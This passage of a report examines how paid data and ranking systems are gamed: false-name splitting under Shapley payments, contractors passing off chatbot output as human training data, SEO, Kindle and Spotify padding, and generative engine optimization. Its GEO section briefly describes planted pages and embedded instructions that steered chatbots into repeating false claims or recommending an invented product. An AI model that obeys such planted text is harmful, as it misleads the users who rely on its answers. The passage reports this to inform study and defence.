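Burnat and Davidson propose paying for clusters of similar works rather than paying each name separately. The buyer compares all the works and links any two that are nearly the same. Works linked directly or through others form a cluster. The buyer keeps one representative copy from each cluster, calculates the Shapley value of the cluster as a whole, and divides that sum among the cluster's owners. A hundred copies of a rose guide then together earn as much as one. Developers already make similar comparisons to remove duplicates from training data.

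The test used eight simulated suppliers, each with 60 examples for training a simple classifier. The table shows what one supplier earned by cheating, as a multiple of its honest income.

| What the supplier does | Equal pay per name | Equal pay per example | Shapley value by name | Shapley value by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits its data among three names | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Submits copies or near-copies under extra names | 2.39 | 1.77 | 1.74 | 0.96 |
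| Submits examples with wrong labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Clustering turned a 74 percent profit from copying into a small loss. The last row also shows why a buyer might accept the complications of the Shapley value. Paying the same for every example gave the supplier of bad data nearly its full income, while the Shapley value cut it by 43 percent.

Clustering had no effect on the supplier that split its data without copying any of it. Someone who has written forty different gardening guides can sell ten under each of four names, and comparing the texts will reveal nothing suspicious. To catch her, the buyer needs evidence of who the sellers are, such as identity documents, bank accounts or licence records.

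The buyer also has to decide how similar two works must be before it links them. In a test on news articles, a fairly loose standard removed all the gain from near-copies, but under a strict one the cheat earned about 1.78 times what it would have earned honestly. A standard that is too loose groups independent suppliers together. In the simulation, this made splitting more profitable than it had been without clusters.

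Journalism would be a hard case because two reporters at the same press conference may write almost identical articles without copying each other. If the buyer puts both articles in one cluster and divides the money equally among the names on them, a reporter who submits hers under three names gets three quarters of it instead of half. Dividing the money by the number of distinct works protects the other reporter better, but only if the buyer can tell who owns what. Similarity alone also can't show which article came first, so someone who copied an article could share the original author's pay.

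Burnat and Davidson did not test their method on a language model. They note that it takes a lot of computation when most works are unique, because there are then almost as many clusters as works. They also exclude deliberate attempts to damage a model from its scope.

In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) deal with the case that clustering misses. They call splitting a "shell company attack" and show that it can pay even when works partly replace each other. Suppose one article is worth $500 to a model, two are worth $750 and three $875. Dana owns two and Eli owns one. If the buyer treats each owner as a single contributor, Dana gets $562.50. If she sells her articles under separate names, she gets $583.33 in total, and the difference comes out of Eli's pay.

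Lee and colleagues propose calculating a Shapley value for each article and paying each owner the total for her articles. Dana then gets $583.33 however many names she uses, so she has no reason to invent one. They prove that this is the only rule that makes an owner's pay independent of how everyone else is grouped while keeping basic properties of the Shapley value, such as paying out the whole total. They also give a faster way to approximate the payments, where the number of calculations grows only slightly faster than the number of works.

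The rule takes the list of articles as given, so a seller can still add copies. She can also gain by splitting a long guide in two if a model needs both parts and neither is useful alone. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the methods, using clusters to deal with copies and Lee and colleagues' rule to deal with names. The buyer would still have to decide what counts as one work.

### Why a fair valuation can be a bad price

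The Shapley value was designed to divide money after the work is done. A buyer still deciding what to order also needs to know what the work will cost, which only the writers know. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that writers may lie about their costs if the buyer pays them by Shapley value or by marginal contribution.

For example, two equally good writers supply one buyer. With all amounts in hundreds of dollars, *T* articles in total are worth 10*T* − *T*²/2 to the buyer, and writing *w* articles costs either writer *w*²/2. The buyer asks the writers for their costs and orders the number of articles from each that gives the largest gain after the reported costs. If both tell the truth, each writes 3.3 articles, is paid her marginal contribution of 6.9, and keeps 1.4 after her costs.

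Now one writer claims that her costs are double their true level. The buyer then orders 2 articles from her and 4 from her colleague. Her pay falls to 4.5 and her real costs fall to 2, so she keeps 2.5. The lie works because her colleague writes most of the articles that she no longer writes. The collection therefore loses little value, and her measured contribution falls by less than her workload does.

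Fan and colleagues consider two older rules under which sellers do best by reporting their true costs. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule pays each seller the amount by which her presence increases everyone else's gains. Under this rule, the writer in the example would keep 8.3 if she were honest and 7 if she lied. The Myerson rule pays a seller her stated cost plus a premium just large enough to remove any gain from lying, and they show that no rule can pay less while covering sellers' costs and keeping honesty in their interest. The two rules give the same result when nothing restricts how much the buyer can order from each seller.

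Getting writers to be truthful costs the buyer money. In the example, each truthful writer receives 13.9, twice her marginal contribution. These rules also assume that the buyer can measure the text's value and knows how many sellers there are. Burnat and Davidson point out that bidders in auctions have long profited from using several names, so a rule that gets people to report their costs truthfully may not stop them from lying about who they are.

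### Machine-written text sold as human work

The best-documented cheating is in the post-training data that companies commission. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through the company each week. On one project described by 凤凰网, several hundred people made up questions a chatbot user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, but a contractor can have a chatbot produce a passable version in seconds and still collect the fee.

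In 2023, a team at EPFL, a Swiss university, hired 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarize 16 extracts from medical papers. Slashdot's *The People Paid To Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work To AI* describes how the team then used its own model to look for signs of ChatGPT, such as a narrow choice of words. The team estimated that between 33 and 46 percent of the workers had used AI, a figure that the trade site Outsource Accelerator also reported. The sample was small and chatbots are especially good at summarizing, so the estimate is weak evidence of how common cheating is in better-paid work.

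More recent evidence shows that higher pay has not stopped people from using chatbots to produce training data. Writers have earned $150 an hour through Mercor, according to *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer's account of the job. In July 2026, *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026) summarized a *New Scientist* investigation that found many people paid to train the most advanced models were using chatbots to do it, against their employers' rules. In September, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for the same reason. Neither report gives a rate of cheating, and the number of people fired is a poor guide to it because that number depends on how hard employers look.

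One worker who used a chatbot told a reporter that she felt no guilt and that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught, according to a passage that Infrapink posted on a web forum. She told the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, such as too many dashes. Another worker had used AI on training tasks for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same.

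Insecure work probably makes cheating more tempting, since someone who expects her job to disappear within a week doesn't lose much if she is fired. In 凤凰网's report, Mercor suspended the copywriter's first project after two days and then cancelled it. Paying by the hour, as Outlier does according to Nieman Lab, removes the reward for rushing, but a worker can still let a chatbot write while she bills for the time.

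It is less clear how much this harms the models, since developers such as the Olmo 3 team also use machine-written examples on purpose. But those developers know which model wrote the examples and can check for its mistakes. When a contractor secretly uses a chatbot, the developer pays $45 an hour for text it could have generated for a fraction of a cent, and may treat the chatbot's mistakes as human judgment. Ilia Shumailov, an Oxford researcher quoted by Outsource Accelerator, warned that models trained on such text pick up earlier models' errors and that there is no simple way to prevent this.

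Employers mostly respond by monitoring people as they work. Mercor required the copywriter to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Outlier used Hubstaff, a program that took screenshots at random moments, and supervisors checked these for chatbots. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) cites internal documents showing that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI use. A worker can avoid detection by running the chatbot on her phone and typing out the answer, but this takes longer, which makes cheating less attractive.

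Academic researchers use milder versions of the same checks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of how reliably people and models classify texts, recruited 165 people online, disabled copying and pasting, and ran several tests for bots. These workers still agreed with the study's other human coders less often than language models did. If that is true of other tasks, a buyer can't catch workers who secretly use models by looking for bad work, because their work may be better than the honest workers'.

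Buyers also check who is doing the work, and cheats have found ways around those checks too. Data workers trade advice in private WhatsApp groups on using AI, hiding their location and keeping several accounts in case they lose one, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts for Outlier and similar companies, which pay more in Europe than in poorer countries. Some of the people buying these accounts are probably honest workers who want a European wage. But anyone who can buy a verified account can also use several, so sellers could use the same black market to get around the identity checks needed to stop them from splitting their work.

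## What happened when search rankings and platform payouts rewarded volume?

Nobody has run a large royalty scheme for training text yet, so predictions about how people would cheat one are partly guesswork. Search engines and subscription services have a long record. Site owners have competed for places in Google's results since the late 1990s, and Amazon and Spotify divide large monthly sums among writers and musicians according to what subscribers read or play. These systems reward something a company can count, as any workable scheme for training data would have to.

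### The trade in links

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them, so a site owner could climb by repeating a popular phrase. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, added a signal that was harder to fake. Their PageRank formula of 1998 treats each link to a page as a vote, and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves:

*PR*(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* Σ *PR*(*j*)/*L*(*j*).

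*N* is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page *j* that links to page *i*, and *L*(*j*) is the number of links on page *j*. With *d* at its usual value of 0.85, a page passes on 85 percent of its score, split equally among the pages it links to.

This worked well while people linked only to pages they found useful. But once a high rank brought in customers, links became worth money. A shop could buy one from a newspaper, whose pages had high scores to pass on, or make its own. The formula gives a page that nobody links to a score of 0.15/*N*. If a spammer sets up a thousand such pages and links each one only to his shop, which has no other incoming links, the shop's score rises from 0.15/*N* to 127.65/*N*, about 128 times the average for the web. The trick resembles false-name splitting, except that the false identities are used to gain votes instead of royalties.

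Large companies bought links too. Thousands of paid links on unrelated websites pushed the American retailer JCPenney to the top of Google's results for general terms such as "dresses" and "furniture" during the 2010 holiday season, according to Berman and Katona (2013) in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*. JCPenney fired its SEO contractor, and Google penalized the site. In a 2010 survey of 1,500 advertisers and agencies, 90 percent did some kind of SEO, while 81 percent bought search advertisements. By 2023 SEO was a business worth $76 billion a year, about fifty times the Anthropic settlement, according to Fortune (2024).

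### Content farms and Panda

Content farms produced new pages in bulk to match what people were searching for. The best known was Demand Media, an American company founded in 2006. Demand Media's algorithm generated titles, and editors checked them before freelancers could choose them as assignments (MediaShift, 2010). The company commissioned a piece only if it expected the advertising income to cover the cost, according to Nieman Lab.

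Suppose 3,000 people a year click on an article about repairing burnt carpet, and advertisers pay a cent per visit. The article brings in $30 in its first year, so it is worth commissioning for $15 but probably not for the $150 a carpet fitter might charge to write a careful one. A better article would earn more only if it attracted more visitors, and most visitors click before reading any of it.

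A TIME reporter earned $15 from Demand Media one evening for an article on burnt carpet, another $15 for tips on recovering data from a hard disk, and $7.50 for finding out whether giraffes are sacred, according to *Working for the Web's Big Content Machine*. Poynter reports that more than 10,000 freelancers were producing some 4,000 articles and videos a day for the company. It paid them $17 million in one year, or 8.5% of the $200 million in revenue it expected that year.

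Some writers did well by working fast. A part-time professor told MediaShift (2010) that he picked easy topics and made himself write at least three pieces an hour, which earned him about $45. Like the gardener, he could work carefully or hastily, and the flat fee led him to work hastily.

In February 2011 Google introduced Panda, a ranking change meant to push low-quality pages down. Weintraub (2011) reported in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* that it affected almost 12 percent of searches. Mahalo, a smaller content farm, lost ground, but the most prominent target, Demand Media's largest site, eHow, did not.

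A second version in April did hit eHow. Search Engine Land's *Panda Update* reports that the site's visibility fell by 66 percent on an index kept by Sistrix, a company that tracks search rankings. Demand Media called such reports "significantly overstated", according to Adweek's *Demand Media*, and reported a 20 percent fall in visits from search engines (Fortune, 2011). These figures measure different things, since a site can rank lower for many searches and keep most of its visitors if it still ranks well for the searches that bring most of them.

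Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* puts eHow's American visitors at 70.5 million in March 2011 and 46.3 million in September 2013, a fall of 34 percent. Investors had valued Demand Media at over $2 billion early in 2011. Its business was fragile because so many of its articles existed only to catch searches, and a change in Google's formula could remove most of their income at once.

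Panda also hit sites that were not content farms. Digital Inspiration's *Site Traffic Improves Two Weeks After Google's Panda Update* describes a "massive decline" in visits from Google to the technology site. Its owner asked Google to reconsider, but came to think an appeal might be useless because the change was automatic and affected many sites at once. He is not an impartial judge of his own site, but his case shows how little an owner can do when an automatic rule penalizes his site.

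### Reviews written for commission

After Panda, people could still make money from search through affiliate links. A shop pays a website a commission when a reader follows such a link and buys something. A site that ranks first for "best headphones" can earn enough in commissions to stay in business even if nobody there has tried the headphones.

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, ran 7,392 searches of this kind about every two weeks for nearly a year, ending in September 2023, and saved the top twenty results each time. Affiliate links appeared on 29 percent of the pages in Google's results, 42 percent in Bing's and 41 percent in DuckDuckGo's. In a large collection of popular web pages, only 2.35 percent had such links.

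That last comparison exaggerates the problem, because most web pages aren't reviews and don't sell anything. A fairer baseline is a simple search engine that searched the same collection by matching words. Affiliate pages made up 18 percent of its results, though it searched fewer pages than Google does.

Pages near the top of the commercial results had more affiliate links on average than those further down. They were also longer and more repetitive, which Bevendorff and colleagues treat as a sign of low quality. This sign is weak on its own, since long texts repeat words more often than short ones. The researchers also sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Among those in Google's results, they counted seven review farms, four outright spam sites and only one site that specialized in authentic product tests.

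Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often disappeared after a change, and affiliate pages slowly became more common again before the next one. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end than at the start. Bing's started with more and improved more. However, the pages' vocabulary kept getting less varied on all three search engines, so the companies may have removed the most blatant spam without improving the pages that replaced it.

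The most common newcomers among the top sites were magazines and other publications that ran a low-quality review section alongside their main work. They could draw on a reputation that a new spam site didn't have. A scheme that paid more for training data from trusted publishers would tempt them to produce low-quality text for it in the same way.

In March 2024 Google banned mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them, and barred outside companies from using a respected site's standing to promote their own pages. Google said its changes that spring reduced low-quality, unoriginal material in its results by 45 percent, but it did not give outsiders the data to check this.

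### When optimization helps good pages

Much SEO is ordinary good practice. *Cracking the Search Engine Code*, in strategy+business, recommends clear product descriptions, sensible keywords and pages that are easy to navigate, which help readers as well as search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues also accept that SEO makes high-quality pages easier to find.

Berman and Katona make a more surprising argument, that even pure manipulation can improve the results. In their model, two websites compete for the top place, and the search engine gives each a score:

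*s* = *q* + *αe* + *ε*.

Here *q* is the site's true quality, *e* is the effort it puts into manipulation, *α* is how well manipulation works, and *ε* is the search engine's error. This effort costs the site *e*²/2 and doesn't benefit readers.

Suppose the good site's quality is one point higher than the bad site's, and the search engine can misjudge each site by up to a point in either direction. Without manipulation, the good site comes first 87.5 percent of the time. Let *α* be 1, and suppose the top place is worth 3 to the good site and 1 to the bad one. The good site then puts more effort into manipulation than the bad one, and its chance of coming first rises to 94.4 percent. If these values are swapped, the bad site's extra effort cancels out the difference in quality, and each site comes first half the time. Manipulation therefore helps readers when the best sites are also the ones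 that gain most from a visit.

Search advertisements can improve the outcome further. A reader who lands on the bad site will go back and try the advertisement for the good one. The bad site therefore gains nothing from ranking first, while the good site avoids paying for the advertisement if it ranks first. So manipulation favours the good site even if the bad one earns more from each customer. The search engine loses advertising revenue, and Berman and Katona suggest this is one reason search companies oppose SEO so strongly.

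The result depends on both sites being able to afford advertisements, on searching again being easy, and on readers recognizing a bad page. The last condition is reasonable for a shop selling dresses but much less so for a made-up headphone review, because the reader may not learn that the headphones are poor until she has bought them and the reviewer has collected the commission.

### Books that grew to 3,000 pages

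Amazon's Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service for e-books, pays for what people read, not just what they click on. Each month Amazon divides a fund among the authors, most of them self-published. At first, a book earned a fixed amount, whatever its length, each time a subscriber borrowed it and read at least a tenth. The Authors Guild's *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* puts that amount at $1.33 to $1.40 in early 2015.

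Amazon at first paid authors once a subscriber had read a tenth of a book, which in an eight-page pamphlet is less than a page. Jeong describes in *Bad romance* how people began producing eight-page recipe and diet books, while others published their books one chapter at a time. In July 2015 Amazon switched to paying for each page the first time a subscriber read it. In its notice, which BroadwayWorld reproduced, Amazon credited the change to authors who had asked for payment to reflect the length of their books and how much of them people read.

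The rate soon fell below half a cent a page, Cader reported in *Kindle Unlimited Payment Drops Below Half A Cent Per Page* (2015). By 2018, a full reading of a 3,000-page book, the longest Amazon allowed, paid almost $14, according to Jeong. The table applies the same rate to shorter books.

| Length of the book | Payment per borrow, early 2015 | Payment per full reading, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pages | About $1.35 | About 4 cents |
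| 300 pages | About $1.35 | About $1.40 |
| 3,000 pages | About $1.35 | About $14 |

The change made little difference to what an ordinary novel earned, but it made pamphlets unprofitable and padding very profitable. Some sellers filled books with machine translations of the same text into several languages, or with junk code. Some romance authors padded theirs less obviously, with ghostwritten stories or with work they had already published and the promise of a new novella at the end. A subscriber who finished one of these books in a month cost the fund more than her $9.99 subscription.

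Some authors put a link at the front of the book that took the reader to the last page, hoping Amazon would count every page in between as read. Techdirt's *Amazon Alters Publishing Rules To Deter Kindle Unlimited Scammers* explains that Amazon was not tracking how long people spent on a page, so it could not tell reading from skipping. Amazon changed its rules in April 2016. Two years later it said that it counted pages with "high precision", but Jeong could not establish whether the links still worked.

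Every dollar that went to a padded book came out of other authors' pay, because the fund was fixed. Gaughran, in *Kindle Unlimited*, complains that Amazon was slow to act and that the automatic checks it introduced in late 2017 seemed to catch more innocent authors than cheats. He is a novelist who campaigned against the practice, and he gives no count to support this. Amazon removed several of the best-known offenders in the summer of 2018, and he found the bestseller lists cleaner for a month or two. Then authors Amazon had missed filled the lists again, and he heard that some of those it had removed were returning under new names.

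The new formula also helped some honest authors and hurt others. The Authors Guild warned that it would cut the income of poets and children's writers, whose books are short. A self-published author called it "a home run for most Amazon authors" in the Washington Independent Review of Books' *Rethinking Amazon's pay-per-page system*. The service has survived the cheating, and its monthly fund grew from $12.4 million in October 2015 to $67.7 million in October 2026, when Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ and added audiobooks, according to Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Amazon still pays only for the first reading of a page and forbids authors to reward customers for reading, according to its *Royalties in Kindle+*.

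AI has since made padding almost effortless. FlowingData (2026) reports that new e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 at the end of 2025, though Amazon says its own figures, which it will not release, don't show such growth. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), whose study *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* is the source of these numbers, ran detection software on more than 50,000 titles and found AI-written text in over half of the books released in 2025. These books had fewer ratings and lower scores than the others, which brought down the average.

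Reimers and Waldfogel nevertheless estimate that AI books made readers about 7 percent better off in 2025 than human-written releases alone would have. A few of the extra books were worth reading, and customers could ignore the rest. Authors who were already active before ChatGPT came out also published more books than they had before. Kindle+ pays nothing for a page that nobody opens, so an unread book takes no money from other authors. In the per-token fund described earlier, a page of filler would earn as much as a page of good writing.

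Amazon has also limited how many titles one account can publish. After the first wave of AI books it allowed at most three new titles a day, Publishers Weekly reported. Since September 2026 the limit has been two a week in each format, which will affect few novelists. A seller of machine-written books can get around the limit by opening more accounts, if Amazon doesn't link them.

### Songs that nobody heard

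Like the first version of Kindle Unlimited, music streaming services made the mistake of paying the same for short works as for long ones. Spotify and most of its rivals pool their revenue and divide the artists' part largely by share of plays. On Spotify a play counts after 30 seconds, so a 31-second track earns as much per play as a ten-minute one. In 2014 the American band Vulfpeck released an album of ten silent tracks, each just over 30 seconds long, and asked fans to play it while they slept. It earned about $20,000 before Spotify took it down.

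Fake listeners are a more expensive problem. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by using software to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. According to the indictment, he once calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, earning about half a cent per play. That comes to about $95 a month per account, many times the price of a subscription. He spread the plays across a huge number of songs so that none would look suspiciously popular.

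The scheme was profitable because an account that plays music all day directs far more money to the tracks it plays than it pays in fees, just as a Kindle Unlimited subscriber who read a 3,000-page romance did for its author. A service could prevent this by dividing each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber plays, since a fake account could then never bring in more than it cost. Spotify kept the common pool and added rules. Since 2024 it has paid nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in twelve months or for recordings of rain or white noise shorter than two minutes, and it has charged distributors for tracks with blatantly faked plays.

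The threshold also denies royalties to real musicians with small audiences. Spotify said that tracks below it had been earning an average of three cents a month, and that this money often never reached the artist because of minimum withdrawals and bank fees. The loss to any one musician is trivial, but a similar threshold for training data could exclude the only guide to a rare orchid because few people need it.

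### From clicks to training runs

Amazon can record which pages a subscriber opened, and Google can see which result a searcher clicked and whether they soon came back to try another. These signals can be faked, but they give a company some idea of what readers want. A developer training a model has no such record and rarely knows which text helped. Berman and Katona's hopeful result doesn't apply to training because it relies on readers leaving a bad page for a better one.

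Retrieval is much more like streaming, since an AI company can log each page it fetches for a user. Suppose it pays a site one cent per fetch. The owner could write a program that keeps asking a free chatbot questions that only her pages answer, and a thousand questions would earn her $10. The AI company would have good reason to catch her, because it would also be paying to produce a thousand answers that nobody wanted.

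Developers have one advantage over search companies because they can keep their choices private. Anyone can look up a page's position on Google, so a spammer can change the page and soon see whether its ranking improved. A developer can spend months filtering text and never reveal what it kept. Paying for text would reveal some of those choices. A seller with a thousand pages could compare her royalty statements from one year to the next, work out what kind of text the filter keeps, and write more of it. Leaving details out of the statements would make cheating harder, but honest writers couldn't check their pay.

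Mistakes also last longer in training. Google could push eHow down its results within days, but a developer that finds a problem in its training text usually has to retrain at least part of the model to remove the effects. Filler is far cheaper to produce now than when Demand Media paid $15 an article.

Finally, the incentive to check for filler depends on who loses money on it. An AI company that buys articles directly has a strong reason to check them, because filler wastes its money and may make its model worse. If the company instead pays a fixed sum into a fund that others divide, filler costs it nothing extra. It can remove the filler from its own training set while the fund keeps paying for it.

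## How do publishers write to be cited in AI answers?

Site owners now compete for places in AI answers, much as they have long done in Google's results. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing a page so that AI answers are more likely to cite or repeat it. The reward may be a visit, a sale, or a reader who remembers the brand. Because GEO works through retrieval, an edit can take effect within a day. However, site owners can see very little of how a chatbot chooses its sources.

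### From question to citation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which running shoes suit flat feet. The chatbot first decides whether to search the web. If it does, it writes its own search query, ranks the pages it retrieves, and cites a few of them in its answer.

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced these steps in the data that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser. The researchers asked its GPT-5.5 Instant setting 80 questions, 20 times each. It retrieved about 23 main pages per answer and cited six or seven. They tested the GPT-5.4 Thinking setting on fewer questions. It ran about 12 searches and retrieved 74 pages per answer, but cited only about eight.

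A page's wording can affect whether it matches the search query, how high it ranks, and how much of it the model uses. But a publisher can't know the query in advance. GPT-5.5 never searched for a user's exact words, and in 70 percent of its answers to Chinese questions it searched only in English. Its results also varied between runs, and 45 percent of the pages it retrieved for a question over 20 runs appeared only once. A site owner who asks ChatGPT one question to test an edit therefore learns almost nothing. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) finds that even with repeated sampling, the margin of error on a site's share of citations is often five to seven percentage points wide.

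Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance of a citation as a product:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search) × Pr(retrieved, given a search) × Pr(cited, given retrieval).

Suppose a chatbot searches the web for 40 of every 100 questions about running shoes. It retrieves a certain shop's page in 10 percent of those searches and cites the page 25 percent of the times it retrieves it, so the shop gets one citation per 100 questions. An edit that raises the citation rate from 25 to 35 percent increases this to 1.4. But if the same edit makes the page harder to find, and the retrieval rate drops from 10 to 7 percent, the shop gets only about one citation again.

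*SAGEO Arena* (2026) tested edits in a complete search system with 171,003 documents. According to Martinez, rewriting only the body of a page made it about 9 percent less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6 percent less likely to be cited.

### The first experiments

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term GEO in *GEO*. For each question, they gave the top five Google results to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and had it write an answer with citations. Then they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model edit it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

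The main measure was the page's share of the words in the answer, with more weight on words near the top. Unedited pages averaged 19.3 percent. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 percent, a relative gain of 41 percent, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2 percent. Repeating keywords from the question, an old SEO technique, reduced it to 17.7 percent.

When Aggarwal and colleagues edited all five pages at once, adding citations to sources more than doubled the share held by the page Google had ranked fifth and cut the top page's share by 30 percent. They saw this as a chance for small sites to compete with large ones. The shares always add up to 100 percent, so a page can gain only if others lose.

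Aggarwal and colleagues summed up their results as a gain of up to 40 percent. According to Martinez, others often present this as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT, but it applies only to pages the model has already received. Even in a further test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them.

### Later tests

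*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same edits on about 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents, and measured how many places earlier the model cited the edited page. With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of edit and subject brought a statistically significant gain, all in product recommendations. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did. The table compares the two studies' results for web questions.

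| Edit | Change in share of the answer (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Places gained in citation order (Puerto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | +41% | 0.00 |
| Add statistics | +31% | −0.53 |
| Improve fluency | +28% | +0.03 |
| Cite sources | +27% | +0.03 |
| Add technical terms | +18% | +0.01 |
| Simplify the language | +14% | +0.02 |
| Sound more authoritative | +10% | −0.04 |
| Use unusual words | +6% | −0.07 |

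The studies don't directly contradict each other, because a model can quote a page at greater length without citing it any earlier. But the edits would have disappointed a publisher who expected them to move her page up. Moving the unedited page to first place among those the model read gained 0.87 places on web questions and 2.77 on retail products. Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary SEO still matters more than rewriting for the model. Ordinary rankings don't guarantee a citation either, since Martinez cites an audit in which 53 percent of the sites in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were not in its ordinary top ten.

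In Puerto and colleagues' study, some edits helped product pages, but they helped less as more sellers used them, and the gain approached zero once all sellers did.

Newer methods adapt to the model instead of following fixed rules. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and put six pages for each on a public website. The six products had identical specifications and nearly identical prices. The researchers left one page's text unchanged and rewrote each of the other five with a different GEO method. They then had ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini and Grok rank the six.

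Texts written with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text based on how a model ranks it, came first for 76 percent of brands on ChatGPT, 68 percent on Grok and 66 percent on Gemini, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. Texts with added statistics came first for only 5 to 11 percent. Current systems respond to optimized text, but sellers can't count on the effect. When prices were equal, CORE's success rate on Gemini fell from 83 percent with the links in shuffled order to between 24 and 29 percent with two fixed orders. A Claude model that read the same texts without web access usually ranked CORE's last.

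Kong and colleagues supplied the links themselves, so they did not test whether the chatbots would have found the pages. CORE had also been tuned on ChatGPT's rankings. All five methods rewrote the customer reviews as well as the seller's description, which a shop could not honestly do.

Evidence that GEO brings visitors is weaker still. Martinez describes a website that edited some of its pages for AI systems. Its total visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unedited pages also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. The estimated effect of the edits in a statistical model was a 1.82-fold increase in visits, though a stricter check could not rule out chance.

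### Planted pages

A new page on an obscure subject can have far more influence than an edited page on a popular one. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took him 20 minutes to write. Within a day Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* quotes him saying that his site doesn't get much traffic, so he could not rely on a strong reputation with search engines.

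He succeeded because he had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no search interest in the subject. Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject with so few reliable pages that weak sources dominate search results. The same trick would be much harder for "best running shoes", where thousands of pages compete. But few pages may also exist about a company's new product, a small-town candidate or a rare illness, and a false answer about any of these could do real harm.

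Some planted text gives the model instructions instead of informing readers. In experiments Martinez describes, such text raised the rate at which AI systems recommended an invented camera from 34 to 59 percent. The researchers controlled the pages used in these tests, and the AI systems have changed since.

### Effects on pages and readers

GEO leads publishers to add figures, quotations, headings and praise to their pages. Puerto and colleagues show a keyboard listing before and after a rewrite that combined several edits. The rewrite turned a plain list of features into a sales pitch under headings such as "Unmatched Performance and Durability". Germain's page was a ranking that put its own author first.

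Some of the added facts are false. Kong and colleagues checked the numbers in their rewritten descriptions against the product specifications. All 80 descriptions with added statistics contained unsupported figures, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention", because the instructions for that method allowed hypothetical data. Only six of the 320 descriptions from the other four methods did, so GEO doesn't require inventing numbers. Inventing them was also a poor strategy here, because CORE did much better with almost none.

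Readers gain when an edit adds a true and relevant fact or makes one easier to find, but not when six sellers of the same product rewrite their pages and one of them moves up. The hopeful result about SEO in the last section depended on readers recognizing a bad page and trying another. Someone who reads an AI answer may never see the page, and the model can't be relied on to judge it for them. Martinez cites experiments in which models gave more weight to how directly a text addressed the question than to signs of credibility, such as scientific references. On present evidence, GEO probably helps readers less than it helps the sellers who adopt it first.

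### How platforms have responded

The most visible response from platforms has been to show their sources. Google puts links beside its AI Overviews, Perplexity cites pages within the text, and ChatGPT provides expandable references, according to *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). These citations let readers check claims, but they also give publishers something to compete for. A citation doesn't guarantee accuracy. Martinez cites an audit of AI Overviews that judged about 11 percent of 98,020 claims to be insufficiently supported.

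Platforms also keep secret how they choose pages, which makes gaming them slower and more expensive. Academics have proposed stronger defences. One compares the retrieved pages with one another before ranking them, and Martinez reports that it cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80 percent with little loss of accuracy. He warns that a strict filter against promotion could also penalise small businesses that honestly describe what they sell.

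### Does the competition settle down?

Publishers can keep rewriting their pages in response to one another. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, ask whether this ever stops. In their model, a page is a point in space, and pages about similar things lie close together. The platform's answer is also a point, which mixes the average of the pages it uses with what the model already knows. A publisher's gain is

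*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *λ*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is her share of the credit, *d*ᵢ is how far she has moved from the page she originally wanted to write, and *λ*ᵢ is how much she minds. Publishers take turns, and each makes any change that leaves her better off.

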